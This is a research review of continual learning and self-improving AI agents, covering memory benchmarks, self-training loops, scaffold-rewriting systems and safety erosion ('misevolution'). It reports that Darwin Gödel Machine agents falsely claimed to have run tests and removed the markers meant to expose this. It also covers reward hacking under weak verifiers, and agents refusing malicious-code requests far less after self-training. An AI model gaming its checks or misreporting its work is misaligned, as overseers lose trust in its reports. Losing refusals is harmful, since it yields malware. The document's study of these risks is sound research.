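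Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way of adding capacity, leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product the software adds to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin tables have a width of 8, the developer trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the tables restores the original model exactly. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

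Herd wrote in 2025 that one technique had "all but eliminated" catastrophic forgetting in fine-tuning, but Transformer reports that forgetting remains a serious problem and may be worse in larger models. Developers can manage forgetting over a few planned updates, when they have the old data and time to test the result. An agent that learned from each day's work would need a remedy that kept working through hundreds of updates, many of them on unchecked data.

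### Nested Learning and other work on weights

Google Research published a more ambitious approach, Nested Learning, in November 2025. It treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Some parts change quickly to follow the immediate context, others change slowly and capture more stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change at all. The fast parts can then learn a new fact without disturbing most of what the network knows.

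Google built a prototype called Hope on its earlier Titans design, in which a small memory module updates its own weights when it receives surprising input. Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and several other designs, and scored higher on common-sense reasoning. It also beat Mamba 2 and another model at finding a particular detail in a very long text.

These tests measure prediction, general reasoning and recall. They don't measure whether a model gets better at a job over weeks while keeping its other skills, which is the issue Patel raised. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said the results didn't resolve forgetting, but suggested that spreading updates over several timescales can reduce it.

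Google researchers have also proposed a "sleep" phase, which DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* describes. While in use, the model keeps new information in short-term memory. At intervals it stops taking input, moves that information into newly added weights, and trains on examples it has generated.

Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech, gives some idea of what a model's weights can do that stored text can't. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, such as elections and typhoons, had a language model write news articles and questions about them, and trained existing models on this material. Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions about the events correctly, compared with 54% for one of the best alternative methods, and the advantage was largest on questions that required linking several events.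 But the updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and an ordinary database search did better on those. The researchers have so far tested Synapse only on invented events, not as a system that keeps up with real news.

### Telling learning from ability

An agent could pass every assignment in the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) without learning from any of them, if its model was good enough from the start. The exam has 120 professional tasks, each made up of five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer maintains an old chip design, first listing the bug fixes it lacks and eventually writing to customers about the faults. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments when given feedback and a second try after a failure. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because an agent that fails one assignment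 automatically fails the rest of that task.

A better design is to run the same agent with and without its memory. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, did this in six areas, including software, sales forecasting and poker. They define the gain from memory as

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, the gain is 15/60, or 25%.

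Each area has a hidden pattern that a model can't know in advance. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent scores higher by using fewer queries, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, and the agent has to notice that part of what it remembers is now wrong.

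The best result was a gain of 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing more than the full record of its earlier work in the context window. The results for GPT-5.4 allow a comparison between types of memory, since the model stays the same:

| Memory used with GPT-5.4 | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 (automatic extraction and retrieval of facts) | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full record in the context window | 20.1% | $18.40 |
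| Codex (full record, compacted when long) | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model updates | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that the plain record beats dedicated memory systems, but while it beat ACE and the notepad here, Mem0 did just as well at the same cost. The sequences were only tens of problems long. On a job that lasted months, the full record wouldn't fit in any context window, and a playbook might do better.

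Asawa and colleagues separated lasting lessons from recall by looking at the first problem after each change in the environment, when the agent could rely only on its earlier experience. ACE and the full record with GPT-5.4 gave almost no benefit on that problem. Their gains came from seeing more problems of the same kind. The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried over the most, though it adapted less well to new information.

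The gains also differed greatly between areas. Claude Code gained 65% in sales forecasting and 44% on the database. The top-ranked system hardly improved at poker, working in an unfamiliar codebase or analysing studies of disease. Experts had confirmed that the disease studies contained something to learn, but the agents seemed to follow misleading correlations. All the systems stored what they learned as text, so the benchmark can't yet show whether changing the weights would have worked better.

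### A head start, or better work?

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on machine-learning research. Five agents worked through series of three to five related problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and results from problem to problem, while another started each problem without them.

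After a quarter of the time, the agents scored an average of 24 points out of 100 higher with memory than without it. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished clearly better with memory, by 7.6 points. The other four agents finished between 0.9 points worse and 0.4 points better.

Qin and colleagues' main measure averages an agent's best score so far over the whole half hour, so it rewards speed. With memory, Kimi K3 gained 21 points on this measure and produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner. Its typical final score without memory was 73, and reaching that score 9.2 minutes earlier would alone add about 22 points (73 × 9.2 / 30), which accounts for essentially the whole gain. When the researchers corrected for both the timing and the quality of the first solution, memory no longer helped any of the agents, which means they had learned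 how to start but not how to get better at improving a solution they already had.

A faster start helps when time is short, and the strongest agents may have had little room to improve on their final scores. Most of the comparisons also rest on a single pair of runs. Still, most of these agents did no better on the fifth problem after working on four similar ones, whereas a person probably would have improved.

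In another experiment on forecasting energy data, every agent started each problem in a fresh session and received only summary cards that it had written earlier. Some agents got cards from the same series of problems, and others from an unrelated one. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as the relevant ones did. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from general advice, or from having cards at all. Very specific cards could do harm, and some led Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of forecasting model.

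Older results show somewhat more carry-over. *CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, gave an agent a written memory in ScienceWorld, a text-based virtual world with tasks such as growing a plant. Memory from earlier work raised the agent's first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and by 13 points on new tasks. Further practice then added 17 points in the new environments and 7 on the new tasks. So lessons from one task helped with another, but in new environments most of the improvement came from practice there.

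Even practice on the spot may run into limits. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave agents 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and fitted their average scores to a curve that levels off:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted limit S_max is 55%. The formula gives a score of about 51% after 12 hours and only about 2 points more after another 12. A curve that fits the first 12 hours well may not fit the next 12, and the formula doesn't show whether the agent had stopped learning or the remaining work was too hard for it.

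Stored text therefore seems a good substitute for learning facts about a particular workplace, such as how a database records prices or where to file a report, but it is a poor one for learning skills, such as judging which of two promising ideas to pursue. Text has one clear advantage over changed weights because people can read and delete it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as important because an agent's memories can also change its goals and make its behaviour less safe.

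### Forecasts for 2026

In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought it needed no special solution, because larger systems would end up with something indistinguishable from human learning.

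Douglas's prediction looked wrong by the beginning of December 2026, at least for the models that companies use. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reported that these models still don't learn continuously, and that staff have to guide them repeatedly, as if they were new employees. The article relies on the founders of a company that sells a remedy, but the benchmarks support their claim. In the remedy, a second model learns how an organisation works and rewrites the prompts, without changing the main model's weights.

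Some companies do update weights from experience. The start-up Trajectory automatically retrains open models on feedback from their users, and its customers include the legal AI company Harvey, according to Inc. Russia. People still supervise the process. This could be called an early form of continual learning, but it is far from an agent that learns a job the way a new colleague would.

Amodei's claim is harder to judge, because developers might hold back a method that works. Goodhart told IBM that users trust current models partly because their weights stay the same. A model that kept learning could behave differently for each user, and a company would be responsible for behaviour it had never tested.

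## Can a language model improve itself, and does the improvement compound?

Language models can improve themselves when something outside them checks the results reliably. In 2025, a small model that set and solved its own programming exercises raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40% to 50%. That year, coding agents that rewrote their own scaffold went from fixing 20% of a set of software bugs to 50%. It is much less clear whether such gains compound, with each improvement making the next one easier to find. A direct test in 2026 was inconclusive.

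*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system helps modify itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised version for further work and improvement. A system that gained ten points, then five, then two would meet this definition, even though it would soon stop improving. Many systems are now described as recursively self-improving, so we can infer little from the label about how much any of them can improve.

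### Models that make their own training data

Self-training usually follows a loop. A model receives or invents a task and attempts it several times. A verifier scores the attempts, and software discards the failures and trains the model on the rest. The loop then starts again with the improved model.

STaR, a method from 2022, used this loop to teach reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning for questions with known answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to right answers. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and had it write reasoning that led to that answer, so that it could also learn from questions it couldn't yet solve. People still had to supply all the questions and answers.

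*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement by having the model write the exercises too. The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For example, a program might return the second-largest number in a list, so that the input [4, 9, 7] gives 7. The model then has to work out one of the three from the other two. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces the output (any list whose second-largest number is 7 will do), or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. In the last case it sees only half of the pairs, and Python tests its program on the others.

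The model also gets a reward for writing useful exercises. It attempts each one several times, and if r is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward is

1 − r, or 0 if r is 0 or 1

An exercise earns a reward of 0.875 if the model solves it once in eight attempts, and 0.125 if the model solves it seven times. Impossible and trivial exercises earn nothing. As the model improves, its old exercises become too easy to earn much, so it has to write harder ones. This gives it something like the evenly matched opponent that a Go program gets by playing against itself.

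The loop began with a single program that returned its input unchanged. After training, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-weight model, had risen from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected, scored 48.6%. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the average rose by 15 points even though all the exercises were in programming. Larger models gained more. A model with 3 billion weights gained 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. A Llama model with 8 billion weights gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on problems that people had collected.

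"Zero" refers only to the exercises. The base models had already trained on an enormous amount of human code and mathematics. Zhao and colleagues also scored only one answer per problem, so their results can't settle whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or just makes a model produce its existing good answers more often. An exercise can also be correct but useless, because the reward depends only on how often the model fails, and a tedious calculation can receive as much reward as an instructive one. The improvement in mathematics suggests that the models learned something general from enough of the exercises.

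*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model writes study notes for itself. SEAL gives the model a short passage and asks it to list what follows from it. It then fine-tunes the model on the passage and the notes, and asks it questions about the passage without showing it the text again. Notes that lead to good answers earn a reward, which trains the model over time to write notes it can learn from.

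| Training material for Qwen2.5-7B | Correct answers after learning one passage | Correct answers after learning 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after reinforcement learning (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

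The model learned almost nothing from training on the raw passage. It learned more from training on its own notes, and after two rounds of reinforcement learning, those notes worked slightly better as training material than notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Further rounds added little, perhaps because the model was already using a good format, with one simple fact in each note.

SEAL also chose its own training settings for an easy selection of ARC puzzles, the coloured grids described earlier. It succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before reinforcement learning. The test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each. The researchers had picked puzzles that a recipe designed by people could solve, and that recipe scored 100%.

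When the model learned one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. SEAL is also slow, because testing a single set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds of fine-tuning and questioning. One round with 50 passages and five sets of notes for each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one at a time. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) describes SEAL as a constrained version of a broader idea, that a model could in principle write any program for changing itself. SEAL only lets the model write training data and choose settings.

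### The verifier limits what the model can learn

Each of these loops depends on a check that the model can't influence. In Absolute Zero, Python computes the right output. In SEAL, people wrote the questions and answers about each passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context window, which would let it learn from text that nobody has written questions about. Its mistakes would then affect the check as well as the notes.

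Suppose that a verifier accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones. If the model solves a fraction p of the problems, the share of right answers in the data it keeps is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Problems the model solves | Right answers in the kept data, if 10% of wrong answers pass | Right answers in the kept data, if 1% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
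| 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |

If a verifier lets 10% of wrong answers through, a model that solves 20% of the problems trains on data that is 29% wrong. On harder problems, of which it solves 5%, about two thirds of the data is wrong. The data gets worse as the problems get harder, and the hard problems are the ones that could take the model beyond its present level. A verifier that was good enough for the first round of training may be too weak for the fifth, when the model has moved on to harder problems.

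The formula is also too optimistic because it treats f as fixed. Training rewards whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers that look right. The model will produce more of these in the next round, so a larger share of its wrong answers will pass. This is reward hacking, and it can make the measured success rate rise while the true rate falls.

Some methods use no outside check and reward the answer the model gives most often or rates highest. Zweiger and colleagues regard these methods as fundamentally limited by the model's ability to judge its own work. Rewarding the most common answer will probably help if the model gets a question right 60% of the time, but it will reinforce the error if the model makes the same mistake 60% of the time.

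Absolute Zero largely avoids this problem by choosing tasks with an exact check. Zhao and colleagues still had to exclude programs whose output can change from run to run, which they tested for by running each program twice. On its own, that test would pass a program that outputs a fair coin flip half the time. A few such errors probably do little damage. But the method can't be directly applied to business decisions, because they, unlike programming exercises, have no exact check.

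### Model collapse

Training a model on its own output without a verifier can make the model worse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of a model trains on text from the previous one, the models lose the rarer parts of the original data. Later generations produce increasingly uniform and eventually useless text. This is called model collapse.

For example, suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and that each new model trains on 1,000 documents written by the previous one. Even if every model copies the original proportions perfectly, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that the next set of documents won't mention the disease. After that, no later model can learn about it. Real training sets are much larger, but they also contain much rarer facts, which can disappear in the same way.

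Other researchers replied that this happens because each generation's text replaces the earlier data. If developers keep the original documents and add the new ones, the errors stop building up. In the example, the document about the disease would stay in every training set. Developers have no reason to throw away their human text, so full collapse seems unlikely. However, machine-written pages will make it harder to collect clean new text from the internet.

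Absolute Zero also differs from the collapse experiments because it runs each program in Python. This adds the program's real output, which the model may not have known, whereas unfiltered text adds no such information. Model collapse is therefore a good argument against training on unchecked output, but a weak one against self-training with a reliable verifier. Keeping the human data only stops the model from getting worse, and improvement still requires a source of better answers. Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that the largest models will have trained on all public human text by 2028, which gives developers a strong reason to look for such sources.

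### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

An agent can also improve itself without training. Its scaffold is ordinary software, so a coding agent can edit it like any other program. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* traces the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who imagined a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the new version is better. Nobody can prove this about a language-model agent. An extra tool, for example, might improve results with one model and worsen them with another.

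*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one simple coding agent with two tools, a command line and a file editor. The agent reads the logs of its failures on a benchmark, suggests a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on coding tasks and stores it in an archive if it can still edit code. For the next round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. Every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked, because a change that doesn't help at first may help when combined with a later one.

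After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20% for the first. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying models stayed the same, but the agents gained new features, including better editing tools, ways of handling long contexts, and a step in which the agent reviews proposed solutions.

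Some of this improvement was catching up, because the researchers had deliberately made the first agent basic and the system partly rediscovered features that human engineers already used. The system also chose agents by their results on the same benchmark that measured its progress, which favours agents that scored well by luck. Still, the new features helped with other models and programming languages, so the agents hadn't merely adapted to one set of tasks.

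The system also found a way around one of its checks. According to The Decoder, agents sometimes falsely claimed to have run unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's parts. In one experiment the system developed a countermeasure that flagged such claims. In other cases it removed the markers that were supposed to reveal them, which improved the score but still let the agents make false claims. A system that can edit its own code may be able to edit the evidence its verifier relies on. Making the verifier more accurate won't prevent that, so the check has to run somewhere the agent can't reach.

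Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built a system called AIDE² around this separation. They work at Weco AI, which sells a research agent, and AIDE² tries to improve an agent of that kind. This agent tries to improve a program, such as code that trains a model, and sees a public score while it works. A second agent rewrites the first one's code and keeps a rewrite only if it raises the score on hidden data. Every version has the same budget, so none can score higher by using more resources.

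In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Its hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent matched or beat Weco's own agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the original set.

The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and put its full history into every prompt. The final agent switched between five strategies and read a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 7 to 50 times shorter. One accepted rewrite added a penalty for suspiciously lucky scores, but the researchers found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

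AIDE² also reduced reward hacking, although it didn't select for this directly. The researchers tested the agents on code for graphics chips, where a change can look fast in isolation without speeding up the program that uses it. The starting agent's solutions had this problem in 55% of cases and the final agent's in 32%, but there were only 38 cases, so the difference is about nine. When a bug crashed one task's scoring script, the agent repaired the script. These results contrast with those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The hidden scores may be part of the reason, but the two systems differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from comparing them.

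Google's *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changes a smaller part of the scaffold. Its agent searches for a solution, for example a faster algorithm, by making hundreds of attempts, many of which build on earlier ones. A short program, the exploration policy, controls which attempts to continue, how many to run at once and when to stop. After each search, a language model writes new versions of this policy. To test a version, the software looks up what happened in the recorded attempts instead of running new ones, which the researchers call "dreaming". The best version then controls the next real search.

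Testing policies on old records takes little compute, but it can't show what a search beyond those records would find. A policy gets the maximum quality score once it reaches the best recorded result, and can then raise its overall score only by using fewer attempts or running more of them in parallel. Dreaming therefore teaches the system to search more efficiently, but the system has to run another real search to find better results.

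Dream-RSI used 317 calls to the agent, 1.7 times fewer than the 550 used by the same system with a fixed policy. The algorithm Dream-RSI found was 18% faster on average over six datasets, but slower on five of them. The most widely reported result, that Dream-RSI needed up to 162 times fewer calls than an earlier system, is not very informative because the two systems used different language models.

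In another experiment, Dream-RSI raised a scaffold's success rate on command-line tasks from 72.5% to 80.9%, or from 129 to 144 successes across two runs of each of 89 tasks. The search had tested its candidates on the same 89 tasks, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. Zheng and colleagues estimated that repeating the search with a fixed policy would cost more than $100,000, and they didn't do it, so we can't tell how much the dreaming contributed.

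Shivam points out in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* that this isn't recursive self-improvement in the usual sense, because the system doesn't create a better model. The same is true of AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine. A better search through a frozen model's suggestions won't find a good idea if the model can't come up with one.

### When do gains compound?

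Suppose that the first round of self-improvement raises a system's ability by 10 points on some open-ended scale, and that each later round yields r times as much as the one before. After n rounds the total gain is

10 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is below 1, the total approaches 10 / (1 − r). If r is 1 or more, it has no limit.

| r | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
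| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 65 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 33 | 159 | No limit |

We can learn very little about the long run from a few successful rounds of self-improvement, because after three rounds, a process that will stop at 100 points looks much like one that will never stop. Benchmarks make this harder to judge because scores can't exceed 100%, so measured gains must shrink near the top even if the underlying ability is still growing quickly.

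The value of r depends on how much better the system gets at improving itself and how much harder the next improvement is to find. If a round makes the system 20% more productive but the next gain takes 50% more work, r is 1.2 / 1.5, or 0.8, and the total gain is 50 points. Srikanth and colleagues cite a long-standing trend in which research yields less for each additional dollar. If AI research follows that trend, a system has to improve considerably each round to keep r at 1.

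The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that self-improvement can build on itself. In one comparison, the full system, in which improved agents rewrote themselves, produced better agents than a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. But the original agent was poor at editing code, so there was a lot of room for improvement in the skill that rewriting requires. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also assume that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks is better at improving itself. A successor system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges agents by the whole line of descendants they produce rather than by their own scores, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

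In the main AIDE² run, the agent built by Weco's engineers did all the rewriting, so the run could show repeated improvement but not compounding. To test for compounding, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. The best agent from the first 50 steps did the rewriting in three new runs, and Weco's agent did it in three others. All six runs started from the same point and lasted 50 steps.

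The average final scores were 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the company's agent. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the company's agent, which could mean it improves models more efficiently. With three runs per agent, the difference could also be chance, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. The original run had reached 0.778, close to both averages. The tasks or the frozen model may have left little room for improvement, in which case even a much better agent couldn't have scored much higher.

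### Three routes, and where each one stands

In 2023, Cotton-Barratt described three ways language models might drive their own improvement, one of which is reflection. If a model gives better answers when it has more time to think, developers can train the next model to give those answers immediately, then let the new model think even longer. He guessed that each such upgrade might cost between $100 million and $100 billion and be worth years or decades of human progress, though he was very unsure of both figures. This process can continue without limit only if more thinking keeps leading to better answers. He thought that humanity as a whole probably meets this condition, but that the models of 2023 probably didn't.

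STaR is a small version of this approach. The wider success of reinforcement learning on written reasoning suggests that the approach can produce large gains in mathematics, where a checker can separate correct conclusions from incorrect ones. In subjects without a checker, longer thinking can also produce more elaborate mistakes, which the next model would learn as facts.

The second route is scaffolding, where models write better scaffolds that help them write still better ones. Cotton-Barratt thought the outcome depended on how quickly the returns diminish, and guessed that they would do so slightly too fast for an explosion. The evidence since then is consistent with his guess but doesn't confirm it. Agents can clearly improve their own scaffolds, sometimes beyond what a company's engineers achieved. But the best-known gains started from simple scaffolds, and good scaffolds for ordinary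 coding now perform similarly when they use the same model. If agents improve their scaffolds mostly by removing avoidable obstacles, they will eventually run out of obstacles to remove.

He was vaguer about the third route, fine-tuning. More capable systems could collect better data from the real world, which would make the next round of fine-tuning more effective, but he doubted that this alone could cause runaway improvement. Absolute Zero and SEAL suggest that models can also make some of the data themselves, but neither shows gains that grow from round to round. SEAL's returns were already shrinking after two rounds. Absolute Zero's gains were larger for larger models, but those models started out stronger rather than becoming stronger through earlier rounds of self-improvement.

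Cotton-Barratt thought a mixture of all three was most likely, along with other help such as faster progress in chip manufacturing. A better scaffold could produce more reliable answers, training on those could produce a better model, and that model could write a better scaffold. This loop would get around the limit that the frozen model places on AIDE² and Dream-RSI. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also imagined agents that rewrite the code for training their own models, but left this for future work because of the cost.

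### AI research as one large loop

AI companies already run a slower version of this loop, with people in it. Their models help write the code and run the experiments that produce the next models. Agents finish a growing share of OpenAI's research tasks without help, which suggests that they are taking over part of the work. But the figures are the company's own and don't measure how much faster its research became.

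The share of work that AI does can grow quickly while the overall pace hardly changes. If agents take over a share s of the work and do it k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If agents do half of the work ten times faster, research as a whole becomes 1.8 times faster. Even if they did their half instantly, research would be only twice as fast, because people would still need the same time for the other half. If agents do 90% of the work ten times faster, research becomes 5.3 times faster. The last tasks to be automated therefore limit the speedup most, and at present these seem to include finding new ideas, the agents' weak point in METR's speedrun test. Large training runs also take time, and a better agent can't shorten them much without more chips.

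These limits don't rule out strong compounding later, because each further task that agents take over has a larger effect than the last. If agents work ten times as fast, raising their share of the work from 50% to 60% increases the overall speedup from 1.8 times to 2.2 times, while raising it from 90% to 100% increases the speedup from 5.3 times to 10 times. A company could therefore see modest effects for years and then a sudden acceleration, even if its agents take over tasks at a steady rate.

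Estimates from early 2026 and from November both put the doubling time of models' time horizons at about 3.6 months. That is very fast progress, but at a steady rate, and the doubling time should be shrinking if AI help were already compounding strongly. AI systems may not yet add much to the pace of research, or they may add just enough to make up for improvements becoming harder to find, which could be one reason the predicted slowdown hadn't arrived. The trend alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it doesn't show how fast the same companies would have moved without their agents.

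## Do agents become less safe as they learn from their own experience?

Agents can become less safe by learning from harmless work. In one experiment, a coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious software before it stored lessons from past programming tasks, and 54.4% afterwards. The lessons may not account for all of that drop, because extra instructions in a prompt can also make a model refuse less. Most of the experiments compare an agent only before and after learning, so they don't show whether it would keep getting less safe as it learned more.

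### Harm without an attacker

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the term "misevolution" for harmful change that arises while an agent improves itself, even if nobody attacks it. They describe an agent as four parts that can change:

θ = (M, mem, T, W)

M is the model, mem its memory and T its tools. W is the workflow, meaning the sequence of steps and the way the scaffold divides work between model calls. After each task, an update rule f produces the next version of the agent:

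θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the record of what the agent did on task i, and rᵢ is the feedback. In the Redis example, the record was the coding agent's session, the feedback was the test results, and only mem changed when the agent saved its note. Designers look for the rule f that maximizes total usefulness over many tasks, Σ u(τᵢ, rᵢ).

The measure of usefulness, u, normally covers only performance. If an update helps an agent solve more tasks but also makes it refuse fewer harmful ones, u rises and the agent keeps the update. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, therefore separates two conditions for accepting a change, an estimate of how useful it will be and evidence that it is safe and permitted. In Shao and colleagues' simpler framework, f includes the second check only if someone builds it in.

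Self-evolution also removes a safeguard of ordinary training. Staff who fine-tune a model can add examples of refusals, but when an agent collects its own data, the absence of such examples may go unnoticed.

### Self-training on harmless exercises

In Absolute Zero, a model sets and solves its own programming exercises. This makes it a good test, because the exercises have nothing to do with harm. Shao and colleagues compared four models trained this way, each with its starting model, on the harmful requests in HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,000). They also tested the two coding models on RedCode-Gen, which has 160 requests for malicious code.

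| Starting model | Safe answers, HarmBench | Safe answers, HEx-PHI | Safe answers, SALAD-Bench | Refusals, RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

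All 14 scores fell, most of them modestly, but the coding models refused far fewer requests to write malicious code. The smaller model went from 50 refusals to 1, and the larger one from 52 to 8.

The first three columns could partly reflect better skills. A judge may count a confused answer to a harmful request as safe, so a model that becomes more capable can score as less safe without becoming more willing to help. This doesn't explain the last column, where the judge counted only clear refusals.

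These models were not very safe to begin with, though. At least two of the four were base models, which had no separate safety training, and the coding models failed to refuse more than two thirds of the malicious requests even before self-training. The results therefore don't show how well a carefully trained commercial model would retain its safety. AgentGen, which trains a model on planning tasks in environments it has invented, started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had already learned to act as an assistant. Its safety score on 2,000 agent tasks also fell.

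Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero themselves for 200 training steps and tested two models on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, so no single bad batch of exercises caused the decline. They found no harmful content in the exercises. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder to imitate the correct solutions that the model had produced. This copy gave safe answers 52.25% of the time, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning and 70.5% at the start.

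Shao and colleagues suggest that the pressure to perform well may be the main reason agents become less safe. But both versions learned from coding tasks alone, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the cause was that pressure or the lack of safety examples. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The damage probably comes from narrow training in general, and self-training makes it more likely that nobody will repair it.

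The third system, SEAgent, operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. It trains by practising on tasks that get harder as it improves. It completed something unsafe in 39.5% of 140 risky tasks before training and 55.3% afterwards. For example, it initially refused to put a horrifying picture in a video meant to startle people on social media, but after training it opened the editor and started work.

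SEAgent was safer before training partly because it was less capable. In an example with a phishing website, the untrained agent clicked on a text box and got stuck before reaching the dangerous button. The trained agent was skilled enough to press it. Its success rate on ordinary word-processing tasks had risen from 4.4% to 31.8%, and an agent that finishes more tasks will also finish more of the dangerous ones. Shao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge whether the agent intended to act unsafely, regardless of whether it succeeded. Unsafe intentions also increased in most categories. The distinction between intent and skill matters less to users, because a harmful action is just as bad when it results from new skill.

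### Programming lessons and malicious requests

The drop from 99.4% to 54.4% happened without any change to the model's weights. Shao and colleagues had SE-Agent, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work on 50 real software bugs for three rounds. It turned its attempts into written strategies, which helped it fix 30 of the bugs instead of 23. The researchers then put these strategies in the prompt and asked for the malicious programs in RedCode-Gen.

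Refusals fell from 159 to 87 out of 160 requests. The share of requests that produced what the judge considered successful malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of the answers were neither refusals nor successes, so many of the requests the agent stopped refusing produced only useless or incomplete programs.

This model started with strong refusals, so the objection about the Absolute Zero models doesn't apply here. But more than the memory changed between the two tests. The first prompt only described the model, in one sentence, as a helpful coding assistant. The second added the strategies and told the model to use lessons from earlier successful engineering tasks to complete the current one. This made a request for a computer virus look like the next in a series of legitimate tasks. The lessons, the instruction to complete the task, or the longer prompt could have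 lowered refusals.

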